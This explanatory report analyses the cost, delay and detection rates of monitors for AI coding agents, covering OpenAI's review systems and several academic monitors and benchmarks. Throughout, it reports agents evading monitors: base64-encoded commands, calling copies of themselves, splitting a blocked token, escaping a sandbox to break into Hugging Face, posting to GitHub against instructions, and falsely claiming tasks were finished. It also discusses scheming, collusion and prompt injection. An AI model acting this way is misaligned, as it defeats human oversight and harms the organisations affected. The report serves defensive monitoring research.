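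If a review times out, the action doesn't run. Codex tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent may reasonably ask again. The session has then lost the full timeout period and an extra step without getting a verdict. Codex also blocks the action if the reviewer crashes or returns an unreadable answer. Letting the action through would save time, but an attacker could then get a harmful action past the reviewer just by making it fail.

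### Harm that stays inside the sandbox

Auto-review doesn't monitor every action. It did not review 93% of the actions in the snapshot, and some actions the sandbox permits can do serious damage.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that inserts malicious code into a copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code, installed in the project folder. Git, the version-control program, often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change might not show up in its list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox. The agent never has to ask for a review because it has only edited a file in the project folder.

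Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review shouldn't be relied on against a scheming model, meaning one that hides its real aims. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent. They recommend using other monitoring as well, including monitoring of the model's private reasoning. OpenAI separately reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after the agents have acted.

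The 90.3% is therefore a detection rate only for overeager actions that reach the reviewer. Suppose half of the harmful actions the sandbox doesn't prevent have to leave it. A reviewer that denies 90% of those catches 45% of the total. A weaker monitor that checks every action and catches 60% of the harmful ones would do better, as it would whenever fewer than two thirds of them had to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't estimate how many do.

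A developer could also use both. In the example session, running Luna on every action and Sol on the four that leave the sandbox would add about 9% to the bill. The agent would have to wait for Luna at every step, unless Luna reviewed the sandboxed actions after they ran.

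## OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents after they have acted

Auto-review can stop an action before it runs, but it checks only the few actions that leave the sandbox. OpenAI also has a monitor that reviews its employees' coding agents after they have acted. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's private reasoning. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

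The monitor caught agents trying to get past monitors by encoding commands in base64, which disguises text as a string of letters and digits. Others called copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. After receiving the same question about the time hundreds of times in one session, an agent began to reply with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, though some readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. The company had found no sabotage, scheming or models deliberately hiding their abilities.

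The monitor also flagged everything employees had reported on their own. One reader pointed out that this is a weak test, since it gives little evidence of how the monitor would handle attacks designed to evade it.

### Reading each session once

A monitor that doesn't have to approve each action can read the session once, after it ends. The 60-step example session leaves a record of about 130,000 tokens. A strong monitor at the main model's price of $4 per million tokens can read it for $0.52, or 19% of the main model's $2.72 bill. A weaker monitor at a quarter of that price costs about the same, 20%, if it rereads the cached record at every step, but it can still stop an action.

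| Monitor | 30 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's price, reads once | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| Main model's price, rereads from cache at every step | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| Quarter price, reads once | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Quarter price, rereads from cache at every step | 18% | 20% | 22% |

A single reading adds a smaller percentage to longer sessions, because the main model's bill grows faster than the record does.

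The monitor can also reason at length. Writing 3,000 tokens of reasoning once adds 6 cents, or about 2%. Writing that much before each of the 60 actions would cost $3.60, more than the agent itself costs, and the agent would have to wait each time.

OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's private reasoning, but this barely changes the percentage overhead. If the agent wrote another 500 tokens of reasoning per step and didn't reread them later, the agent would cost 60 cents more and the monitor 12 cents more, because reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. The overhead would still be 19%.

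Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra now have deeper caching discounts, which reduce the main model's bill. At these discounts, a single reading at the main model's price adds 27% to that bill. The monitor that costs a quarter as much per token and rereads from cache adds 18% if it gets the same discount.

Bulk discounts could reduce the 27% overhead, but only if the developer accepts a longer delay. OpenAI's discounts on background requests would cut the overhead on an Astra session to 19% with the two-hour completion window and 16% with the eight-hour one. A developer who wants every review within 30 minutes can't rely on either window. Anthropic's half-price bulk processing, which also returns results later, would cut the overhead on an Opus 5.5 session to 14%.

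### A strong monitor or a small one

In the online discussion of the March post, the reader who worried that a scheming model might not report itself added that people monitor models because they don't trust them. The OpenAI researcher who had shared the work agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company had to measure it. The researcher still favored using the most powerful models as the main monitors for now, partly because most of the misbehavior OpenAI saw came from agents obsessed with finishing the task or appearing to finish it. Such an agent has no obvious long-term aim that another copy of the model could protect.

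OpenAI also reviews each session several times with different monitors, including older models, which gives some protection against collusion. Each extra reading at the main model's price would add another 19% to the bill in the original example.

The researcher was asked about evasion and expected the monitor to catch it, because an agent has to plan an attack on the monitor before carrying it out and the planning would be visible in its reasoning. That is less certain now. OpenAI says that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

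OpenAI has since compared monitors of different sizes. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the smaller Terra and Luna models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from tuning the monitor's instructions for Sol. According to Diario TI, OpenAI gave no detection rates.

The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-5.6* lists launch prices of $5 per million input tokens for Sol, $2.50 for Terra and $1 for Luna. At those prices, reading the example session once would have cost 65 cents with Sol, 33 cents with Terra and 13 cents with Luna. Luna's summer price cut brought its figure below 3 cents. Without detection rates, an outsider can't judge whether the extra cases Sol catches justify its higher price. But when the monitor reads a session afterward, that extra cost is incurred only once per session, and nobody has to wait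 for the larger model to finish.

### Sessions that last for days

Reviewing a session after it ends is less useful if the session lasts for days. OpenAI ran into this problem with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes why OpenAI paused access to the model. In one test, a scanner detected a password-like authentication token and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program rejoin them when it ran. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that saw only one action at a time.

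OpenAI restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue. Pausing limits the damage in a long session, but a false alarm can leave the agent idle until the user responds. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

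### The system since October

A more serious incident also occurred in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for those tests. It then extended the monitoring and described it on October 29 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

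NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers. Probes look for worrying patterns in the main model's activations. A model then reviews what the probes flag, along with a random 5% of what they don't flag. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the agent's record with outside evidence, such as network logs, to decide whether to alert a person.

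Reviewing a random 5% of sessions helps OpenAI find out what the probes miss. If a full review adds 19% to the cost of a session, reviewing one session in 20 adds about 1% to the total cost of all sessions.

Internal coding traffic skips the probes, so the reviewing model reads all of it. OpenAI therefore doesn't get the saving that Anthropic gets on chat traffic by putting a probe first. The reviewing model runs at the end of each turn, when the agent hands control back to the user, and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space.

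Reviewing after each turn can cost much more than a single reading if turns are frequent. Suppose the user in the 60-step session steps in after every ten actions, and the monitor reads the agent's full context each time. At the main model's original example price, the six reviews would cost $0.66 (24%) with caching, or $1.92 (71%) if the cache expired between turns.

Summaries have the opposite effect because they keep the record short. If an agent summarized its work every 120 steps and continued from a 10,000-token prompt, the overhead would stay near 12% however long the agent ran. But the reviewer would see only one stretch of the work at a time, so the investigating agent can read the full history.

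OpenAI's coverage claims have changed along with the system. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, an outside group, tested the system and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models qualified for monitoring. This estimate covers a different category from the coding traffic in the 99.9% claim, and it applies to the system before its expansion. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools.

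A version of the system also covers some customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Diario TI reports that agreements not to retain customers' data can limit the context available to this monitor.

### OpenAI's own cost figure

OpenAI said in August that the new monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that customers won't be billed for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

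OpenAI's figure is close to the 19% for reading the example session once, but the match may be partly luck. The 19% comes from list prices and one coding session. OpenAI's figure is for compute, and it dates from ten weeks before the company described the four layers. It also applies only to the monitored work. If that work used a quarter of OpenAI's total compute, for example, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

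The accounts of the October system give response times but no new compute figures. For internal coding, reviewing actions afterwards is only part of the overhead, because OpenAI now also requires Auto-review for all internal Codex use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). If each Auto-review uses as much compute as one step of the main model, it adds 7% to the original example, and the two kinds of review together add about 26%.

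### How far an agent can get before anyone looks

In 30 minutes, an agent can take 150 more actions at the example session's 12 seconds per step, or 180 at 10 seconds per step. The example session lasts 12 minutes, so it might finish long before a person looks at it.

The delay can be longer if the review doesn't start until the agent stops. Diario TI reports that the monitor OpenAI used until July ran only when the agent handed control back to the user. The outside testers found that an agent could put off its review indefinitely by continuing to act. OpenAI is now moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. An action taken just after one check could therefore go unnoticed by people for 45 minutes, enough time for 225 more actions, even if the review took no time.

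OpenAI has turned paging off for its internal coding agents. Paging runs at all hours for frontier training, and only during working hours for other traffic that has it. Diario TI attributes these limits to false alarms. So although a false alarm doesn't hold up an agent that has already acted, too many can delay the response to a real alert. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

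### Harm that can wait and harm that can't

Late review works best when serious harm takes many steps. In September, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. At 12 seconds per step, a model could take 90 actions in those 18 minutes. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened the containment.

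OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the actual break-in at Hugging Face, so the half-hour delay would hardly have mattered. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself and has published no independent check of the result.

Late review can also be enough when people can undo the action. If an agent writes a security flaw into a program, a reviewer can remove the flaw before the company releases the program. If the agent copies a password, staff can change it before anyone misuses it.

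The delay may not matter for research into how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using internal monitoring to study failures in real work, and notes that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how models would act without them. In training, penalizing a model when its reasoning reveals misconduct may teach it to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. The monitor runs separately, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

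Late review can't restore a deleted file that had no other copy, or take back what people have already read. The long-running model once posted its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although it had been told to post them only to Slack, the company's internal chat. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The model had taken an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so checks every 30 minutes would have given OpenAI at least one chance to catch it before it posted, while a check at the end of the turn would have come too late.

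## Experiments in which the monitor cost as much as the agent, or more

Anthropic and OpenAI have published overheads of about 1% to 24%. Academic researchers have measured much higher ones, partly because they seldom use a monitor that needs much less compute than the agent. In two papers from the autumn of 2026, the monitor was usually the same model as the agent or one that needed more compute per token. Its overhead ranged from 38% to several thousand percent.

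### Judging system calls

The text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do, as Wu and colleagues found when they hid deletions inside ordinary-looking tools. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) addresses this by checking system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It holds each call before allowing or refusing it, so it can let a tool run and refuse only the call that deletes a password file.

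One coding task requires about 28,000 of these decisions. Joos and Pradel calculate that having a language model make them all would add about $13 and 25.5 hours to a task that the agent alone completes in a minute for about one cent. AgentBouncer therefore uses fixed rules and stored decisions for almost everything. A list of 60 rules allows routine calls, such as those that run standard system programs, and settles 97% of cases. AgentBouncer also reuses each of the model's decisions until the task ends. The model can extend an approval to a whole folder, for example when a test is about to write many temporary files there. With these measures, the model makes 7.8 decisions per task.

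Joos and Pradel measured the overhead on 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from public software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the monitor, so the monitor had no price advantage. They tested other systems on the same tasks, including three that also call a model repeatedly. AgentSentinel watches events on the machine, has a model judge them after they happen, and kills the process if an event looks dangerous. Drift has a model write a plan and then checks the agent's commands against it. The third, a simpler design, uses Llama Guard 4, an open classifier with 12 billion parameters, to check every command.

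| System | Monitor calls per task | Agent's cost (cents) | Monitor's cost (cents) | Added cost | Added cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 0.95 | – | – | – |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 38% | 5% |
| AgentSentinel | 63.7 | 1.04 | 3.38 | 364% | 6% |
| Drift | 35.3 | 1.13 | 2.47 | 280% | 8% |
| Llama Guard on every command | 38.1 | 2.02 | 0.87 | 200% | 5% |

AgentSentinel made eight times as many calls as AgentBouncer and added almost ten times as much to the cost. Each call added 5% to 6% in both systems, so most of the difference came from the number of calls.

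Llama Guard's false alarms cost more than its checks. It blocked 72% of harmless commands, and the cost of running the agent more than doubled as it tried to work around the refusals. The agent solved 1% of the tasks, compared with 71% without a monitor.

Making fewer calls didn't weaken the protection. Of 340 staged attacks, 10.6% succeeded against AgentBouncer and 33.8% against AgentSentinel, which often reacted too late. In 24 attacks, it killed the process only after all the damage was done. Two attacks got past AgentBouncer because it reused decisions. In one of them, the model had approved reading a harmless system file and extended the approval to the whole folder above it, so a malicious tool could later read a kernel setting there without a check.

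### Where the waiting time came from

AgentBouncer lengthened the average task by 79%, from 60 seconds to 108. AgentSentinel added 356%. The number of calls explains less here, because AgentBouncer added about 6 seconds per call and AgentSentinel only 3.4.

AgentBouncer's model made 7.8 judgments at 3.3 seconds each, which accounts for only 26 of the 48 extra seconds, although Joos and Pradel attribute the delay to these judgments. The other 22 seconds may come from holding some 28,000 system calls while a separate program looks up the rule for each one, which would be less than a millisecond per call. AgentSentinel watches events without holding them, so it avoids this delay.

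If the agent had used the same number of tokens at four times the price, AgentBouncer would have added about 10% to the cost. It would still have added 79% to the time, unless the agent also worked more slowly. Joos and Pradel suggest using a faster model for the judgments, such as a small one trained only for this task.

### A monitor that reasons about every action

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, studied agents that take actions they know to be unauthorized. The agents worked on simulated tasks, such as exporting data or granting access, in which one fact determined whether an action was allowed. The monitor was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. For each action, it read about 2,000 tokens of the agent's history and reasoning, then wrote about 1,800 tokens of its own reasoning before giving a verdict.

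The researchers compared the compute for one check with the compute for the agent's own turn, across 3,424 decisions by four open models. They calculated both figures rather than measuring them on the hardware. The calculation counts roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, plus the work of relating each token to earlier ones.

| Agent | Total parameters, from the name | Parameters used per token | Monitor's compute ÷ agent's, cached | Without the monitor's cache |
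|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 25.6 billion | 4 | 7 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30 billion | 26.5 billion | 8 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 41 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 64 | 108 |

Even when Qwen checked another copy of itself, the check used four times as much compute as the agent's turn, because the monitor processed more tokens. The agent used compute equivalent to about 600 tokens per turn, counting both the new text it read and the text it wrote, while the monitor's reasoning alone was three times as long.

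Reasoning accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the monitor's compute in all four cases. If the monitor had answered in one word, a check would have used about as much compute as a turn by Qwen or Muse, but still several times as much as a turn by Gemma or gpt-oss.

The checks were also slow, averaging 33 seconds on one H100, a widely used data-center GPU. The slowest tenth took more than 55 seconds. The agents' own turns took 6 seconds for gpt-oss, 9 for Gemma and 30 for Qwen. By the slowdown formula from the worked example, checking every action before it ran would make the gpt-oss agent take almost seven times as long and the Qwen agent about twice as long.

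The extra compute didn't improve detection. The monitor scored a random unauthorized action higher than a random permitted one 94% of the time, and a simple classifier that read the agent's internal state did equally well.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Gemma and gpt-oss need so much less compute because they are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Gemma uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, and gpt-oss uses 4 of 32.

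Qwen uses nearly seven times as many parameters per token as Gemma, although the two models are similar in total size, at 27 billion and 26 billion parameters. The Gemma agent also processed only about 370 tokens per turn, and together these two differences produce the ratio of 41.

A monitor can therefore have fewer parameters than the agent and still use more compute. A dense model with 8 billion parameters, for example, would need about twice as much compute per token as Gemma. By contrast, gpt-oss would need only a seventh of Qwen's compute per token. If it checked the Qwen agent and wrote the same amount of reasoning, the check would use a little over half as much compute as the agent's turn, instead of four times as much.

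Counting only the parameters in use can also mislead. A server must keep all of a mixture-of-experts model in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. When the server handles many requests together, their tokens use different experts, so it loads most of the model at each step. The difference in cost between Qwen and Gemma is therefore probably smaller than the difference in arithmetic.

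Because companies rarely publish either number for their frontier models, customers still have to compare prices instead.

### Reading the agent's internal state

A probe avoids most of this computation because it uses numbers the agent has already computed. The classifier in *The Agent Knew* reads the agent's internal state after the agent has finished reasoning and before it writes the command. The classifier multiplies the numbers in that state by fixed weights and adds up the results. This takes 56,000 to 133,000 operations, about a hundred-millionth of the compute for the agent's turn, and 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor.

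In practice, the system also ran the agent's model an extra time to obtain the internal state, a step that the hundred-millionth figure leaves out. With that extra run, each check took between 32 and 97 milliseconds. Even the slowest check would add less than 2% to the shortest average turn.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay for DART, a system that looks for attacks split into several requests that each seem harmless. DART measures how far each new piece of text moves the agent's internal state in a direction associated with harmful behavior, and raises a flag when the total passes a threshold. On six open models, DART added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. The arithmetic should take only microseconds, as in *The Agent Knew*, so most of the delay probably comes from obtaining the internal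 state.

Wang and colleagues had a separate model with 4 billion parameters predict three possible futures at each step and judge whether they were dangerous. This took 6.7 seconds, longer than the 3.9 seconds an agent with 8 billion parameters took to complete a step.

Probes like these need access to the main model's internals, so a customer who uses Claude or GPT through a paid interface can't add one.

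Each model also needs its own probe, which someone has to train on labeled examples. For *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 3,210 labeled runs from three open models to train probes that detect when an agent falsely claims to have finished a task. A probe may also need retraining for a new kind of problem. The one in *The Agent Knew* responds to the agent's belief that an action is unauthorized. When attackers hid instructions in tool results, the agents mistook these instructions for the user's wishes, and the probe flagged fewer than 10% of the resulting actions. After the researchers retrained it on 29 tasks of this kind, it flagged almost 90%.

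### The cost of acting on a flag

The measured costs of reading internal states mostly cover the check itself, but a flag usually makes the agent do more work. After a flag, MCAIR has the agent review its own record, which can add up to six steps during a task and two more before the final report. In the 60-step example session, all eight extra steps would increase the main model's bill by about 20% and the time by 13%. A session without flags would have no extra steps. When the prompt urged the agent not to give up, the reviews cut false claims of success by Google's Gemma3-12B from 58% of runs to 18%.

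In *The Agent Knew*, the first flag in a task makes the agent rewrite its turn while the system adjusts the agent's internal state. Each later flag sends a request to an approver. On authorized tasks, where every request is a false alarm, Fayyazi and colleagues counted between 0.015 and 0.51 requests per task, depending on the agent. In one test the approver was Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on, so those few actions again required a compute-heavy monitor. It passed about a quarter of the requests to a person.

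When DART raises a flag, it adds a warning to the conversation and the agent rewrites its next action. On one set of tests, DART flagged 12% of harmless conversations, and the share of harmless conversations in which the agent refused rose from 7% to 15%. For those users, a wrongly refused task is far worse than a half-second wait.

### Applying the results to frontier models

Joos and Pradel used a commercial model, so their 3.3 seconds per judgment was measured on a service that already handles many customers' requests together. It matches the time Wu and colleagues measured for Luna, so a developer who uses Luna this way today should expect a similar delay. The 79% is less certain because the tasks took only a minute. In a longer task, the model might make fewer judgments per minute as stored decisions accumulate.

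The 33-second checks in *The Agent Knew* ran one at a time on a GPU. When the researchers ran 24 checks together, each used only 3.2 seconds of GPU time, about a tenth as much. This reduces the compute per check but doesn't make the monitor faster. If one GPU handled all 24, the group took about 76 seconds to finish, so some checks may have taken longer than they would have alone. Grouping requests on the agent's server would also reduce the agent's GPU time, so the monitor's overhead relative to the agent may not fall tenfold.

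The ratios of 4 to 64 are probably too high for a frontier coding agent. The simulated tasks had short turns, while the agent in the example session reads and writes 2,000 new tokens per step and also incurs a charge for rereading its record. If a monitor reread that record from its own cache and wrote 1,800 tokens before each verdict, it would add about 160% to the bill at the main model's price, or about 40% at a quarter of that price.

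The delay carries over more directly, because it depends on the length of the reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, 1,800 tokens take 18 seconds. If the monitor wrote that much before every action, the 12-minute session would take half an hour, regardless of the monitor's price.

A probe that reads internal states should use an even smaller share of the compute on a larger model, because its number of operations depends on how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and that grows more slowly than the model's total compute. Anthropic and Google already run probes on chat traffic, so serving many requests together is no obstacle. The tests on agents used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none included an agent trained to hide its intentions from the probe.

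## How small a monitor can be before it misses too much

The smallest models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost an eightieth as much per new token as those companies' flagship models, and a developer could run an even smaller open model. But a weaker monitor may let through more harmful actions or raise more false alarms. Its price doesn't include the damage those actions do or the extra work for the agent, which is at least one step per false alarm.

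Among the cheapest monitors, these errors soon cost more than the lower price saves. In the 60-step example session, a GPT-6 Luna monitor that rereads the whole record adds 1.4% to the bill of a GPT-6.2 Astra agent, less than the 1.7% that one extra step adds. Replacing Luna with a free monitor would therefore lose money if the free one wrongly blocked one more action per session than Luna does.

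### Detection by model size

Pramod and colleagues, whose cost formula appears in the worked example, ran the same monitoring prompts on four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. Their test sessions contain two kinds of attack. In split tasks, the user breaks a harmful goal into requests that look harmless on their own. For example, drafting an email, opening an account and writing to a company's employees together make a phishing campaign. In injections, a tool result contains an instruction to do something the user never asked for.

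The table shows results for a monitor that reads the whole conversation but rates only the agent's latest action. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful session higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. "Caught" is the share of harmful sessions the monitor flags while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

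| Parameters | Split tasks, AUC | Split tasks, caught | Injections, AUC | Injections, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.90 | 78% | 0.81 | 46% |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 90% | 0.92 | 73% |
| 9 billion | 0.95 | 93% | 0.96 | 88% |
| 27 billion | 0.95 | 95% | 0.98 | 99.8% |

The 2-billion-parameter model needs roughly a thirteenth of the largest model's compute per token. It performed fairly well on split tasks, and its AUC rose to 0.94 when the prompt asked about the intention behind the whole conversation. On injections, the largest model missed one session in 500, while the smallest missed more than half.

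The smallest model caught 59% of injections when it saw only the agent's latest message, but only 46% when it saw the whole conversation. In the worked example, rereading the whole record costs almost five times as much as reading the action alone, so a developer would pay more for worse detection of injections. On split tasks, the extra text raised the share caught from 69% to 78%.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to detection. Llama 3.1, an older model with 70 billion parameters, caught 79% of injections, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. Gemma 4 caught 99.7%, although it uses only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It does about as much arithmetic per token as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which caught 73%, but takes up far more memory. (Gemma also wrote most of the text in the test sessions, which may have helped it.)

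The wording of the question put to the monitor can matter more than its size. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen had an AUC of 0.61 on injections when it rated the intention behind the whole conversation, while the smallest model reached 0.81 by rating the latest action. The harmless sessions in this test also contain an injected instruction, which the agent ignores. A monitor that rates the whole conversation reacts to the instruction in both cases, but rating the latest action can reveal whether the agent followed it.

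Specialized classifiers had a similar problem. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 83% of split tasks but only 49% of injections, about the same share as the smallest general-purpose model. Its list of harmful content has no category for an agent that obeys someone other than its user.

### What a high AUC can hide

AUC covers every threshold, including ones at which the monitor would flag half of all harmless sessions. Suppose a monitor scores 10% of harmless sessions above every harmful one, and the other 90% below every harmful one. Its AUC is 0.90, but at any false alarm rate below 10% it catches no harmful sessions.

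Something similar happened in the benchmark when Pramod and colleagues tried to lower the limit on false alarms from 10% of harmless sessions to 2%. In five of the six main tests with Gemma, no threshold met the lower limit, because the monitor gave the highest possible score to more than 2% of the harmless sessions. The detection rates in the table therefore don't show how small models would perform at false alarm rates below 1%, which companies selling to the public need.

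Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.945 on split tasks but caught only 55% of them, partly because it gave a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. A threshold of 10 produced no false alarms in the sample, but a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, which was over the limit. The researchers got a finer scale from the models on their own hardware by averaging five answers. Getting one from a rented model means paying for more answers.

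A 10% limit may be tolerable if the agent can try something else after a flag, as it can in Claude Code's auto mode. That mode wrongly blocks an action in roughly 8% of sessions with 20 harmless checks. But if a person had to review every flag, a company with 100,000 sessions a day would have up to 10,000 false alarms to review daily.

Some kinds of false alarm persist with a larger monitor. Pramod and colleagues also built sessions in which the agent helps with the early parts of a split task, then refuses the first clearly harmful step. The 2-billion-parameter monitor flagged 36% of these sessions, and the 27-billion-parameter one flagged 40%. Some companies might want these flags because the user does have a harmful goal, but reviewers still spend time on an agent that behaved correctly.

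### Few false alarms because of few flags

A monitor can have a low false alarm rate because it rarely flags anything. One that never flags anything has no false alarms but misses everything. One that flags 20% of sessions at random has a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 80%. The two rates add up to 100% for any monitor that flags sessions at random, so a useful monitor has to get the sum well below that.

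*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of question answering, coding and reasoning. Half contain misbehavior, and each of these has a harmless counterpart. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, was among the models that missed the most and had relatively few false alarms. But Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also a small model, had one of the highest false alarm rates, as did the 70-billion-parameter version.

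The researchers also asked the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, which makes a check longer and so more expensive.

| Monitor | Miss rate, verdict only | False alarm rate, verdict only | Miss rate, with evidence | False alarm rate, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
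| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

For the first three models, asking for evidence mostly made the monitor more likely to flag an action, and the false alarm rate rose by more than the miss rate fell. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. A longer answer isn't necessarily more accurate, so a developer has to measure both error rates after changing the prompt.

All of these false alarm rates would be far too high for a coding agent, but the benchmark probably overstates them. Many of its harmless examples are good answers to harmful or misleading requests, and such answers are easier to mistake for misbehavior than ordinary file edits.

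### Training a small monitor

A developer can train a small open model for monitoring instead of relying on a prompt. Yang and colleagues found that a monitor trained this way can do very well on the kind of misbehavior in its training data and badly on other kinds. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of insecure code and also tested it on specification gaming in code, where a model passes the checks on a task without achieving the task's purpose.

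| Qwen3-8B | Insecure code, missed | Insecure code, false alarms | Gaming in code, missed | Gaming in code, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| After training on insecure code | 0.3% | 3% | 90% | 1% |

On gaming, the trained monitor had a false alarm rate of only 1%, but it missed about 90% of cases. The two error rates add up to 91%, and guessing would give 100%, so the monitor did little better than guessing. Checking only the false alarm rate would have made the training look successful. After training on the researchers' full collection of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 78% of the gaming.

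A research team reported a better result in June 2026 with a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The team started with up to 8,700 records of agents at work, some harmless and some containing sabotage or scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed each record, giving the evidence, the best innocent and guilty explanations, and a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the assessments, and the team trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate the ones that passed. Further training by trial and error added little when the team tested it on older Qwen models.

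The team then tested the monitor on six datasets not used in training. They cover sabotage of machine-learning research (MLE-Sabotage and a ControlArena set called Rogue Eval), code that configures servers, personal-assistant tools (AgentDojo), office tools (SHADE-Arena) and general computer use (CUA-SHADE-Arena). The monitors saw only the agent's actions, not its private reasoning. The team scored the monitors by the part of the AUC where the false alarm rate is below 20%, averaged over the six datasets.

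| Compared with the trained 27-billion-parameter monitor | Models used with a prompt only |
|---|---|
| Worse | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Better | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The trained monitor was therefore better on average than the model that wrote its training examples. It cost less per check than the models it beat, and substantially less than the larger models that beat it.

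That price advantage may already be gone. Fayyazi and colleagues timed a similar Qwen model with requests grouped together, and one check that read 2,000 tokens and wrote 1,800 took 3.2 seconds of GPU time. That is roughly 0.2 cents if the GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, assuming the GPU is kept busy and leaving out the cost of training. The same number of tokens costs 1.1 cents on Haiku 4.5 but 0.11 cents on Haiku 5.5, which came out after the comparison. The team's results don't show whether the trained monitor also detects more than Haiku 5.5.

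Training also lets the monitor work from a short prompt, an advantage that the price per token doesn't reflect. The team's full description of scheming was in the prompt only while Gemini was writing the examples. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, may send its classifier tens of thousands of tokens of instructions. But a company that changes its policy may have to retrain the monitor instead of editing a prompt.

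The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The June monitor was larger, learned from written assessments as well as labels, and was tested on material closer to its training data, since both consist mainly of agents carrying out sabotage. Adding the training data that differed most from the rest improved its results on the new datasets the most. After training, the larger model still did better in each of the four model families where the team trained two sizes. But the smaller models gained more from additional examples, so good training data can partly make up for a smaller model.

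### A cheap reader and a stronger judge

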